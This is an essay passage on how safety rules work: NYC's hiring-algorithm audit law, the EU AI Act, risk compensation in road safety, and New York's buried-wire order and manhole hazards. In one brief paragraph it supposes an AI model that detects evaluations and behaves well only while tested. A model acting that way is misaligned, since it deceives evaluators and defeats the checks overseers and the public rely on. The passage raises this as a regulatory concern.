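New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a disclosure rule, meaning it makes companies publish information about a risk but doesn't require them to reduce it. It covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must get a yearly independent audit of the software for bias by race and sex, post the results online, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

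The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Publicity, applicants' choices and the threat of action under other laws were meant to push employers towards fairer tools.

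For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The researchers found 18 audits, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would be covered, depending on how each described its hiring process. Outsiders can't check those descriptions. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers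 that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a ratio that low may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Breaking the disclosure rule may well be cheaper for an employer with a bad result, so the law gives it a reason to hide the results the public most needs to see.

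Even honest audits left gaps, because auditors could omit groups that made up less than 2% of the data, where small numbers give unreliable ratios. Employers omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, and most of the missing ones concerned Indigenous groups. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, which removed the hazard only for New York applicants.

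City officials might have found what the students couldn't, but they hardly looked. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit calling the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

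This makes the lack of complaints poor evidence that the law was working. In *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, Columbia News Service reported that a department spokesperson said the city had received none. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and those who suspected it might have had trouble getting a complaint through. The 32 companies had also all published audits already, so neither count of problems, one or 17, covers employers that had published nothing.

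The department disputed that non-compliance was widespread and blamed limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to research why complaints were so rare. *Null Compliance* had attributed the reliance on complaints to the law itself, which it said gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The state's auditors thought the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department seldom used it.

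Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but nobody has yet shown whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

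A supporter of ordered fixes can fairly blame the drafting. The law let employers decide whether it covered them, created no central register of audits and required no particular result. A stronger version could require every large employer to declare which tools it uses, and auditors to send their findings to the city, including unfavourable ones. But "the rule was badly written" can become an excuse as hard to disprove as Paz's claim about displaced harm. To avoid this, supporters have to say what makes a rule good before they see its results. Sceptics can also reply that the companies a law will bind usually help to shape it, so loopholes like these may be the normal outcome.

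### The kind of rule that AI laws mostly use

The EU AI Act uses all three kinds, but most of its duties for high-risk systems are management rules. Providers must run a risk-management process and a quality-management system, and keep technical documents that authorities can inspect. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which resembles a performance rule without a number and is less firm than the Act's ban on nudification apps.

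Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, so the most important management rules in force are those for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

The Act also gives companies some of the discretion that weakened Local Law 144. A provider whose system falls in a listed high-risk area, such as hiring, can still conclude that the system isn't high-risk. Unlike a New York employer, it must write down its reasons and show them to authorities on request. Officials can therefore challenge the decision, but they have to ask for the reasons first.

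California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a management rule that also requires disclosure. The largest developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk for a model. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it some reason to keep its promises but also a reason to word them vaguely.

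### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that people may take more risks when they feel safer, but they disagree about how much of a fix's benefit this cancels. Supporters expect the loss to be usually small, so a regulator can order the fix and allow for it. If the loss is most of the benefit, even a well-written rule may achieve little, because the loss comes from the public's behaviour rather than from a loophole in the rule.

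Supporters and critics of ordered fixes also disagree about how often hazards move elsewhere. The crime reviews favour the supporters, but companies, unlike burglars, can redesign a product or sell it somewhere else. Older orders to fix wiring, pipes and buildings are a closer comparison, and enough time has passed to see where the danger went.

For AI, the success of an ordered fix depends heavily on whether training can remove a dangerous ability from a model or only suppress it. If training can remove it, a regulator could order a result that holds at every access point. If training can only suppress it, the order may produce a model that passes its tests but is still dangerous.

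A well-written rule also needs auditors who can tell a removed hazard from a hidden one. New York's officials missed most of the problems that the state's auditors found in public documents. An AI model may be harder to check, because a model that detects when it is being tested can behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. Such a model would pass a performance rule based on that evaluation.

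## Whether people take more risks once they feel safer

Road safety researchers have long asked how much of a safety measure's benefit people lose by being less careful. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn their new stopping distance and leave less room in front. Vrolix (2006) quotes them at the start of *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a long review of what drivers did when their cars and roads improved. How far such evidence applies to AI depends on why people react to some safety measures and ignore others.

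### Peltzman's drivers and Wilde's thermostat

From the mid-1960s, US regulators made carmakers fit safety devices such as seat belts, padded instrument panels, and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that the devices had not reduced deaths at all.

In Peltzman's model, drivers want to stay alive but also want to arrive sooner or enjoy some speed. He called these other goods "driving intensity", and more of it brings a higher chance of death. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so extra intensity adds less risk than before, and the model predicts that the driver will speed up. It doesn't predict by how much, so the driver could end up much safer, slightly safer or no safer. Pedestrians face the faster car with no protection from the belt.

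Peltzman estimated the size of the effect from US accident records for 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, allowing for alcohol, young drivers, speed, income and other influences. Actual deaths were no lower than projected. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more accidents that damaged only property.

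The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains it by comparing people to a thermostat. People have a target level of risk, which they accept in return for the benefits of driving, smoking or working fast, and they adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches it. On this theory, a wider road reduces accidents only until drivers notice that it is safer. A lasting reduction requires lowering the target, for instance by rewarding workers who have no accidents. Wilde's theory therefore favours incentives over engineering, but the ILO Encyclopaedia notes that such rewards lead people to under-report minor accidents.

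Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger, but the same thing would have happened if drivers had no target level of risk and were just careful while they learned something unfamiliar. Nobody has a good way to measure such a target, so supporters can explain a lasting fall in accidents by saying that the target dropped, as Wilde did for the lower accident rates in periods of high unemployment.

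### The offset as a fraction

The disagreement is easier to follow with a formula:

Net benefit = engineering benefit × (1 − offset)

The engineering benefit of a fix is the harm it would prevent if everyone behaved as before. For a new chatbot filter, that might be 100 cases of harm a year. The offset is the fraction of this benefit that people lose by being less careful.

| Offset | Extra cases from carelessness | Cases prevented overall | Meaning |
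|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | People behave as before |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | People give back some of the benefit |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | The fix achieves nothing, as Peltzman found and Wilde predicts in the long run |
| 1.2 | 120 | −20 | The fix makes things worse |

The offset can also be negative. If the filter reminded people that chatbots can be dangerous and made them more careful, it might prevent 110 cases, an offset of −0.1.

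The formula fails for a fix that does nothing. If the engineering benefit is zero, the net benefit is zero whatever the offset, yet people who believe in the fix may still become careless and come to harm. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that covers this case. It distinguishes objective safety from subjective safety (how safe people feel) and predicts more accidents whenever subjective safety grows faster than objective safety. A company that hides a hazard and announces that the hazard is gone may therefore leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

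### Car rules and seat belts

Peltzman's estimate did not hold up well. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to the statistical model greatly altered the result, and their own analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel the lives saved inside cars. John Graham, who co-wrote two of these papers and later wrote *Risk vs. Risk* with Wiener, is one of the best-known writers on the side effects of regulation, and he thought this one was modest.

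Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only how large the response is in particular cases.

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because governments introduced them at different times. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23%, while deaths had risen by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though they cautioned that something else might have caused the increases. Garbacz, who had found little offset in the car standards, found signs of it in seat-belt data from New Zealand and the United States. Most tests up to 2006 found some offsetting behaviour, according to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering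 (2006), but those tests relied on totals for whole states or countries, which can't show what any individual driver did.

Comparing belt use with deaths can mislead because danger makes people buckle up. If drivers wear belts more often where the roads are dangerous, belts will seem linked to deaths even if they make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), addressed this by studying the changes in belt use that followed new laws, since a law gets people to wear belts without making the roads more dangerous. Their data covered every US state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly. When Cohen and Einav ignored the problem, as some earlier researchers had, they reproduced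 those researchers' results.

They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. If carelessness explained the whole gap, the offset would be between about 0.46 and 0.73. That range is probably too high, because the government's estimate may have been optimistic and people who wear a belt only because the law makes them may differ from those who already wore one. But the offset may still be above zero, since a careless driver who hits a tree adds to the deaths inside cars without changing the pedestrian count.

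*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most estimates for people outside cars were close to zero, with a few exceptions. For example, when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars usually rose after a state strengthened an existing law.

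Experiments on individual drivers suggest why a small offset is plausible. Janssen observed people on a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands and found that those who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when required to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers also tended to drive closer to the car in front. People can evidently change their driving measurably without causing nearly enough deaths to cancel the benefit of belts.

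### Brakes, bottle caps and helmets

The offset seems to be much larger for anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. In the 1980s Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without them. The cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. An offset of about 1 fits these results. But taxi drivers have more to gain from speed than most people, and a study of one company's accidents could easily miss a modest benefit.

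Larger datasets also gave disappointing results. NHTSA, the US agency that published Kahane's estimates of lives saved, reported that in several analyses extra single-car crashes almost completely cancelled the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Changed behaviour may not explain all of this. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, a car with anti-lock brakes was 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because it stopped faster than the car behind it could. That can happen even if nobody drives less carefully, so a researcher who attributed the whole shortfall to carelessness would overestimate how much of the benefit was lost to riskier driving.

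Child-resistant caps may have made people careless about products that didn't have them. The US Food and Drug Administration required the caps on aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. Viscusi called this a "lulling effect". Some parents left the awkward caps off, and others trusted "childproof" bottles too much and became less careful with medicines generally. On this account the offset was above 1, though Viscusi acknowledged the data couldn't separate the effect of the caps from other changes in the 1970s.

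Later evidence is more favourable to the caps. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, cites a reduction of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five after child-resistant packaging was introduced. It also reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve packaging that meets the standard. The caps mainly delay a child, which helps only if an adult is near enough to step in, so parents who treat them as a complete barrier are overestimating the protection they give.

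There is little sign that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, 3 were mixed and 2 supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists who wore helmets behaved more safely. That could be because cautious people choose to wear helmets, which would hide any risk compensation in the surveys and crash records. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) avoided this problem with an experiment. Participants wore an eye tracker fixed to either a helmet or a baseball cap and were told nothing about safety. Those in helmets took more risks on laboratory tests, although a helmet couldn't have protected them from anything there. The result is interesting, but it is far from showing that helmets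 make people cycle dangerously.

The evidence therefore supports Peltzman's theory better than his 1975 finding. People sometimes offset a safety benefit by taking more risks, and the share they offset ranges from roughly none for helmets to perhaps all for the Munich taxis' brakes. Wilde's theory is much harder to defend, because if people kept to a fixed level of risk, they would have cancelled the benefit of seat belts long before 2019.

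### Why people react to some fixes and not others

Hedlund tried to explain this variation in a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention researchers. Vrolix reports that Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. The AI column below applies them to a chatbot company's publicly announced filter.

| Condition | Question | Anti-lock brakes | Announced chatbot filter |
|---|---|---|---|
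| Visibility | Do people notice the measure? | Yes, whenever they brake hard | Yes, if they hear the announcement |
| Effect | Does it change how people feel or what they can do? | Braking becomes easier | Users and parents may feel safer |
| Motivation | Do they gain anything by changing? | They arrive sooner | They spend less time checking answers or supervising a child |
| Control | Are they free to change? | Mostly, since police rarely stop them | Almost entirely at home, less so at work |

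Motivation probably explains some of the most extreme results. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes did not, on average, change the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers who feel safer have an obvious reason to drive faster.

Visibility matters most for mandated fixes to AI, because people can react only to fixes they know about and a company under pressure has reasons to choose one that outsiders can see. Parents have a new reason to relax if a company adds a "teen safe" badge to its app, but not if it retrains its model and tells only the regulator. The badge may also be the weaker measure, in which case a small safety gain comes with a large drop in caution. A regulator could require companies to state what a fix doesn't cover when they announce it. This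 would be better than keeping every fix secret, since people need to know which products are dangerous.

Seat belts are highly visible, yet drivers offset little of their benefit by taking more risks, so visibility alone is not enough to cause much compensation. Lund and O'Neill suggested that feedback also matters. Drivers can feel better brakes working every time they stop, but a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. Lund and O'Neill therefore expected more compensation for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make accidents less harmful. By that reasoning, a chatbot that stops making obvious mistakes could make its users careless about subtle ones, because every good answer gives them another reason to stop checking.

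Risk compensation matters less for people who set out to do harm, since a filter gives them no reason to feel safer. The people it protects may take more risks because they feel safer.

### Drivers who trust a machine

People who rely on a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it, which researchers call automation complacency. Some of the best early evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap behind the vehicle in front. Vrolix describes several tests of the system.

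In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers approached a stationary queue of traffic that the system could not detect. Those using the system braked too late and hit the queue more often than those without it. Stanton and colleagues made the system fail while twelve people were using it, and four hit the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker put 18 drivers on a test track and asked them to brake when the car ahead showed its brake lights. With the system on, they reacted within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was strongest in drivers who scored high for sensation seeking.

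These were small studies of an early technology, and drivers in a simulator face no risk of injury. But Nilsson's drivers knew the system's limits and still had trouble recognising when they needed to take over. That is a bad sign for fixes that only tell people to pay attention, and it helps explain why Tesla's 2023 recall addressed how its cars monitor drivers.

Warnings and safety labels on AI products should have opposite effects. A disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes is supposed to make people feel less safe, so the main danger is that they stop noticing it. Sweden's drivers lost their extra caution within a year of switching sides of the road, a change much harder to ignore than a line of small print. A label that certifies a chatbot as safe for children makes people feel safer, whether or not the chatbot has improved. An evaluation needs to measure whether users check important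 answers, and whether they still do so several months later. Testing only whether they can remember the warning would miss both problems.

### People required to oversee algorithms

Many governments require a person to oversee the algorithms they use to help make decisions, and the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. This looks like a strong safeguard because the person could catch a mistake before it affects anyone.

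Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed about 40 such policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence Green reviews suggests that people cannot. The policies also give false assurance about flawed algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm, since an agency can point to the official who approved the decision.

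The cruise-control experiments give some support to Green's pessimism. The drivers had one machine to watch, and outside a simulator their own safety would have been at stake. An official may have hundreds of files to review, and a mistake usually hurts someone else. Green said that overseers handle many cases on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). But an official often has minutes rather than seconds to decide, and can ask for more information. Oversight might work tolerably well where the reviewer has time, expertise and real power to overrule the machine.

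A small amount of false assurance can cancel a small benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency's algorithm makes 50 serious mistakes a month and a hurried reviewer catches a fifth of them, leaving 40. The agency trusts the reviewer and tests the algorithm less, so the number of mistakes rises to 65. The reviewer works as carefully as before and still catches a fifth, so 52 get through. The engineering benefit was 10, but the net benefit is −2, which makes the offset 1.2.

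Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. The agency would therefore have to demonstrate the reviewer's success rate. This process would take time, and the quality of the public review would depend on the evidence the agency provides.

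### When companies take more risks

The agency in that example compensated even though none of its users did. A company can do the same after a fix by offering a product to more people, connecting it to more sensitive systems or cutting other safeguards. Users may be as careful as before, but there are more of them or they can do more damage.

Suppose an image tool with a million users produces 100 abusive images a month, and a filter reduces that to 40. The company decides the tool is now safe enough to offer to everyone. With two million users it produces 80 images, so the offset is about 0.67. With three million it produces 120, more than before the filter, and the offset is about 1.33. In each case, the company can truthfully say that it has reduced abuse per user by 60%.

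Wilde's work is useful here even if his theory is wrong. He pointed out that accidents per kilometre had fallen greatly during the twentieth century while accidents per head of population had not, because people drove so much more. He also imagined a cigarette half as deadly as the usual kind. A regulator who counted deaths per cigarette would see only an improvement, even though smokers might smoke more, fewer people would quit and more would start.

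People usually get something out of using a product, so more use isn't necessarily bad. The company might also have expanded without the fix, so not all growth afterwards should count towards the offset. But regulators have more control over companies than over users. They can't make a parent keep supervising a child, but they can require a company to report total harm as well as harm per user, or to get approval before it offers the repaired product to a new group.

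### An experiment to measure the offset for AI

To measure the offset for AI users, a researcher has to separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of users knowing about it. One way is to randomly assign users to four groups and give them tasks in which the chatbot sometimes makes harmless, planted mistakes. The results below are invented.

| What users get | Mistakes they act on, per 100 tasks |
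|---|---|
| The ordinary chatbot | 20 |
| A working safeguard that nobody mentions | 10 |
| The same safeguard, announced | 13 |
| An announcement with no safeguard behind it | 24 |

The unannounced safeguard prevents 10 mistakes, which is its engineering benefit. The announced one prevents 7, so the offset is 0.3. The announcement alone causes 4 extra mistakes, which is the harm from a cosmetic fix that people believe in.

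The experiment should last for months, because reactions can fade or grow. It should also record whether users become less careful with other chatbots, as Viscusi thought parents did with other medicines. Its main weakness is that people may behave differently when a mistake could cost them money or hurt their child. A company could reduce this weakness by introducing a real safeguard in different regions at different times and randomizing the order and the announcements. Researchers could then compare serious incidents across regions, much as Cohen and Einav compared states. The same rollout could measure risk compensation by the company if the company also disclosed how many people used the product in each region, what it allowed the product to do and which other safeguards it had dropped.

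## What past infrastructure orders did to the hazards they targeted

A safety measure can move a hazard even if nobody becomes careless. New York's order to bury its electric wires is an especially useful older case because Thomas Edison predicted in print that burying them would only move the deaths elsewhere.

### The deaths of 1889 and the order to bury the wires

In the 1880s, lighting companies ran high-voltage wires above New York's streets, among the telegraph, telephone and fire-alarm wires. Many of the lighting wires carried 2,000 volts or more to arc lamps, a powerful early kind of street light. If a lighting wire touched a telegraph wire, the telegraph wire could kill someone several blocks away.

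A law already required the companies to bury their wires, but they resisted. According to a City University of New York history of the blizzard of 1888, one company threatened to leave the city, and the legal disputes continued for most of 1889.

Then six people died in five weeks. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889* lists the dead as a fruit dealer and five men who worked for lighting or telegraph companies. The last was John Feeks, a Western Union lineman who touched a live wire above a lunchtime crowd on 11 October. Thousands of people watched his body burn in the wires for most of an hour.

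Three days later the city's arc lights went out on Mayor Hugh Grant's orders (Jonnes, 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*). The courts stopped protecting the poles, and city workers cut down miles of wire. Too few underground conduits were ready, so many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter. Within a few years the overhead wires were gone, which also made the power and telephone networks much more reliable, according to the Museum of the City of New York.

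### Edison's case against burial

In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (November 1889), Edison argued that the plan to bury high-voltage wires would result only in "the transfer of deaths to man-holes, houses, stores, and offices". He said no known insulation could hold a high-voltage current for long. Underground, moisture, coal gas and air would eat into the insulation until current leaked into neighbouring wires. A telephone line or a low-voltage lighting wire could then carry a deadly current indoors, to customers who handled their appliances freely because they believed them harmless.

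Edison gave the example of two underground conductors in the Edison company's own network that had crossed near Wall Street. They carried only 110 volts, but the current melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones around it. Edison asked what 2,000 volts would have done in a conduit next to hundreds of telephone wires.

Edison wrote that if New Yorkers wanted to be rid of a nitroglycerine factory in their city, no one would suggest putting it underground. He thought the steam boiler was a better model. The city had made boilers safe by limiting their pressure and inspecting them regularly, and it could limit voltage, the electrical equivalent of pressure, in the same way. He proposed a maximum of 600 or 700 volts for direct current and wanted to ban alternating current.

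Edison said companies used high voltages only to save money on copper and land. A typical circuit ran forty arc lamps in series at 50 volts each, or 2,000 volts. Splitting the lamps into four circuits of ten would reduce the voltage to 500 per circuit but require two and a half times as much copper.

City health inspectors apparently also favoured a voltage limit, recommending 260 volts. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, November 7th, 1889* reports that they tested nine alternating-current circuits, four of which were already underground. Earlier tests had rated the insulation on all nine very highly, but the inspectors measured 150 to 600 volts between each circuit and the earth.

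Neither Brown nor Edison was a neutral witness. Edison's companies sold direct current at no more than 220 volts, so the proposed limit would have cost them nothing, while a ban on alternating current would have shut out their main rival, Westinghouse. *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co, Frank Seymour Hastings* (1889), a file of letters, shows that the two men worked closely together. In March 1889 Brown asked Edison to back a $5,000 scheme to buy Westinghouse equipment and expose its faults. The scheme would help Brown to "shut off the overhead alternating current circuits" in the state and would "head off investors". Edison also signed a testimonial for Brown to use in Scranton, Pennsylvania, where Brown was pressing for a 300-volt limit.

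Edison's commercial motive may explain what he left out, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. In *Letter from Samuel Insull to Thomas Alva Edison, January 19th, 1889*, his associate Samuel Insull reported that the Edison company's underground junction boxes had recently exploded twice in New York, twice in Chicago and once in Boston. A colleague thought that gas had seeped into the boxes and that a spark from a blowing fuse had ignited it. For the several hundred boxes already in the ground, the colleague could suggest only airing them out every few months. Insull worried that more explosions would seriously damage the company's reputation. Edison's article, published ten months later, didn't mention the explosions. It described the melted paving stones and assured readers that such accidents on the Edison network posed no danger to the public.

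### What stayed under the street

Part of Edison's prediction came true within months. *Electric Lighting*, a report in the Otago Daily Times of February 1890, quotes a cable from New York describing explosions in the new conduits as "alarmingly numerous". One explosion threw several tons of pavement into the air, and the falling debris injured pedestrians. The suspected cause was again leaking gas and a stray spark.

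New York's manholes still catch fire, though now the gas usually comes from the cables. Their insulation wears out, salty water from winter roads gets into the damage, and leaking current makes the insulation smoulder and give off explosive gases. THE CITY, a local news site, obtained Fire Department records of more than 45,000 manhole emergencies from 2009 to 2018, including nearly 4,000 dispatches for explosions. It also found lawsuits and news reports describing injuries to at least 57 people. Con Edison, the utility that owns most of the manholes, said its count of explosions was "not even close" to the Fire Department's, and neither the utility nor the department could explain the difference.

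Manhole fires do not appear to be disappearing. A later article by THE CITY reports 6,104 in the year to June 2021, up from 2,587 the year before. In August 2026, manhole fires in the Bronx injured three firefighters, according to *3 firefighters hurt as early morning manhole fires cause chaos* (Cosgrove, 2026).

Edison's voltage limit would not have prevented most of these fires. Two Con Edison engineers explain in T&D World's *Manhole Safety* (2019) that the main cause is worn insulation on the local cables that supply buildings. Those cables carry 120 or 208 volts, less than the maximum on Edison's own network.

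### Jodie Lane and the inspection rules

The other danger under the street is stray voltage, which occurs when current leaks from a damaged wire into a metal object such as a manhole cover or lamp post. On 16 January 2004 it killed Jodie Lane, a 30-year-old doctoral student walking two dogs in the East Village. Someone had wrapped a wire in the wrong kind of tape a year earlier, and the metal cover above it became live when the tape wore away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Utility Looks for ‘Stray Voltages’ After Woman’s Death* (2004). On the day Con Edison announced the cause, an electrician hired by the New York Post found another electrified cover nearby.

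Con Edison had not searched for stray voltage before Lane's death, a company spokesman admitted in WNYC's *Con Edison After Jodie Lane*. The state's Public Service Commission was surprised to learn that three major utilities had never tested for it and had no plans to, according to PULP Network's *Niagara Mohawk Withdraws Request to Delay Mobile Scanning for Stray Voltage* (2009), a post by a group that represents utility customers. The commission suspected that its own pricing rules, which gave companies more freedom in how they ran their systems, had drawn the utilities' attention away from safety.

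It ordered utilities to conduct yearly tests of every structure the public could touch and to inspect all their equipment every five years. For Con Edison, this meant testing more than 700,000 structures a year. In the first year, the company found 1,214 live structures, 1,083 of them streetlights, according to Scienceline's *Stray Voltage Still on the Loose* (2006). It then developed vans that can detect a leak of one volt as they drive past. In 2007, it surveyed the system six times and found 5,427 cases, according to its *Stray Voltage Shocks Drop Nearly 80 Percent* (2008). In 2024, with twelve scans a year, it dealt with 8,166 cases, according to *Electric*, a company web page.

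Reported shocks fell from 285 in 2004 to 84 in 2009, according to T&D World's *ConEd Stray Voltage Testing Decreases Shocks for 5th Straight Year*, even as the company found more leaks. It found more because it searched more often and because the vans also picked up leaks on scaffolding and other objects that the hand-held test skipped. The fall in shocks is better evidence of whether the streets became safer than the number of leaks found, though it is imperfect, since people may have been quicker to report a shock in 2004, the year Lane died.

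How a utility searches for a hazard can matter as much as whether it is ordered to search. In 2008 Niagara Mohawk, a utility in upstate New York, tested mostly by hand and found 178 cases of stray voltage in its own equipment and 433 in streetlights across its whole territory. Power Survey, a firm that sold scans done from vans, said it had found 320 around Buffalo in 32 hours. The firm had an interest in that comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the utility had met its testing duty and still missed many live structures.

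Even if testing finds every live cover, the old wires stay in the ground, and a cover that passes can become live the next day. Sakis Meliopoulos, an engineer who advised Con Edison under a court settlement that followed Lane's death, praised the testing but wanted the company to install devices that cut the power as soon as current leaks. Many European cities had required such devices for nearly 20 years. Con Edison replied that installing 250,000 of them would take time.

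The new rules seem to have done much less about manhole fires and explosions. THE CITY found that these had stayed at about the same level since 2005. After 14 years of inspections, Con Edison's engineers concluded that the defects they found were not good predictors of these events, so crews had spent years repairing faults that mostly weren't the cause. Manhole incidents also didn't count towards the safety grade that the commission considers when Con Edison asks to raise its prices, and the commission had never fined the company for one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict less effort on a danger that doesn't affect the grade, although manhole fires may also be harder to prevent than shocks.

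### How far Edison was right

Edison was right that insulation would fail underground and that people would be hurt in and around manholes as a result. But he also claimed in the article that burying the wires would increase the danger to life and property, which is a perversity argument in Hirschman's sense. That claim is true only if more people died after burial than would have died with the wires still overhead.

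Nobody can work out how many lives the burial order saved, because there seems to be no count of deaths for the years just after burial to compare with the earlier ones. The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reprinted a tally from official records of 25 people killed by lighting wires in New York City in two years, and 116 across the United States in nine. Brown counted 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and thought that this was little more than half the true number. According to the Electrician, a trade journal, interested parties had exaggerated the danger. NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* describes the statistics on electrocutions in the mayors' papers as scant.

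A rough comparison still suggests that the order reduced deaths. The 25 deaths occurred when the city had about 1.5 million people. By February 2022, it had more than 8 million and had gone over 13 years without a fatal manhole incident. The last one killed George Dillman, a Con Edison cable splicer, in October 2008. Better equipment and training must explain some of the improvement, and they would have made overhead wires safer too. But if burying the wires had only moved the deaths underground, manhole deaths should have continued at something like the old rate.

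The danger shifted partly from workers to the public, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer. Most victims of the overhead wires were linemen and other employees, whereas an electrified manhole cover can kill anyone who walks over it.

Edison also presented burying the wires and lowering the voltage as alternatives, but New York eventually did both. Transformers, which work with the alternating current that Edison wanted to ban, let a utility send power at high voltage and reduce the voltage before it reaches a building.

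### Smokestacks, levees, lead pipes and a steamship

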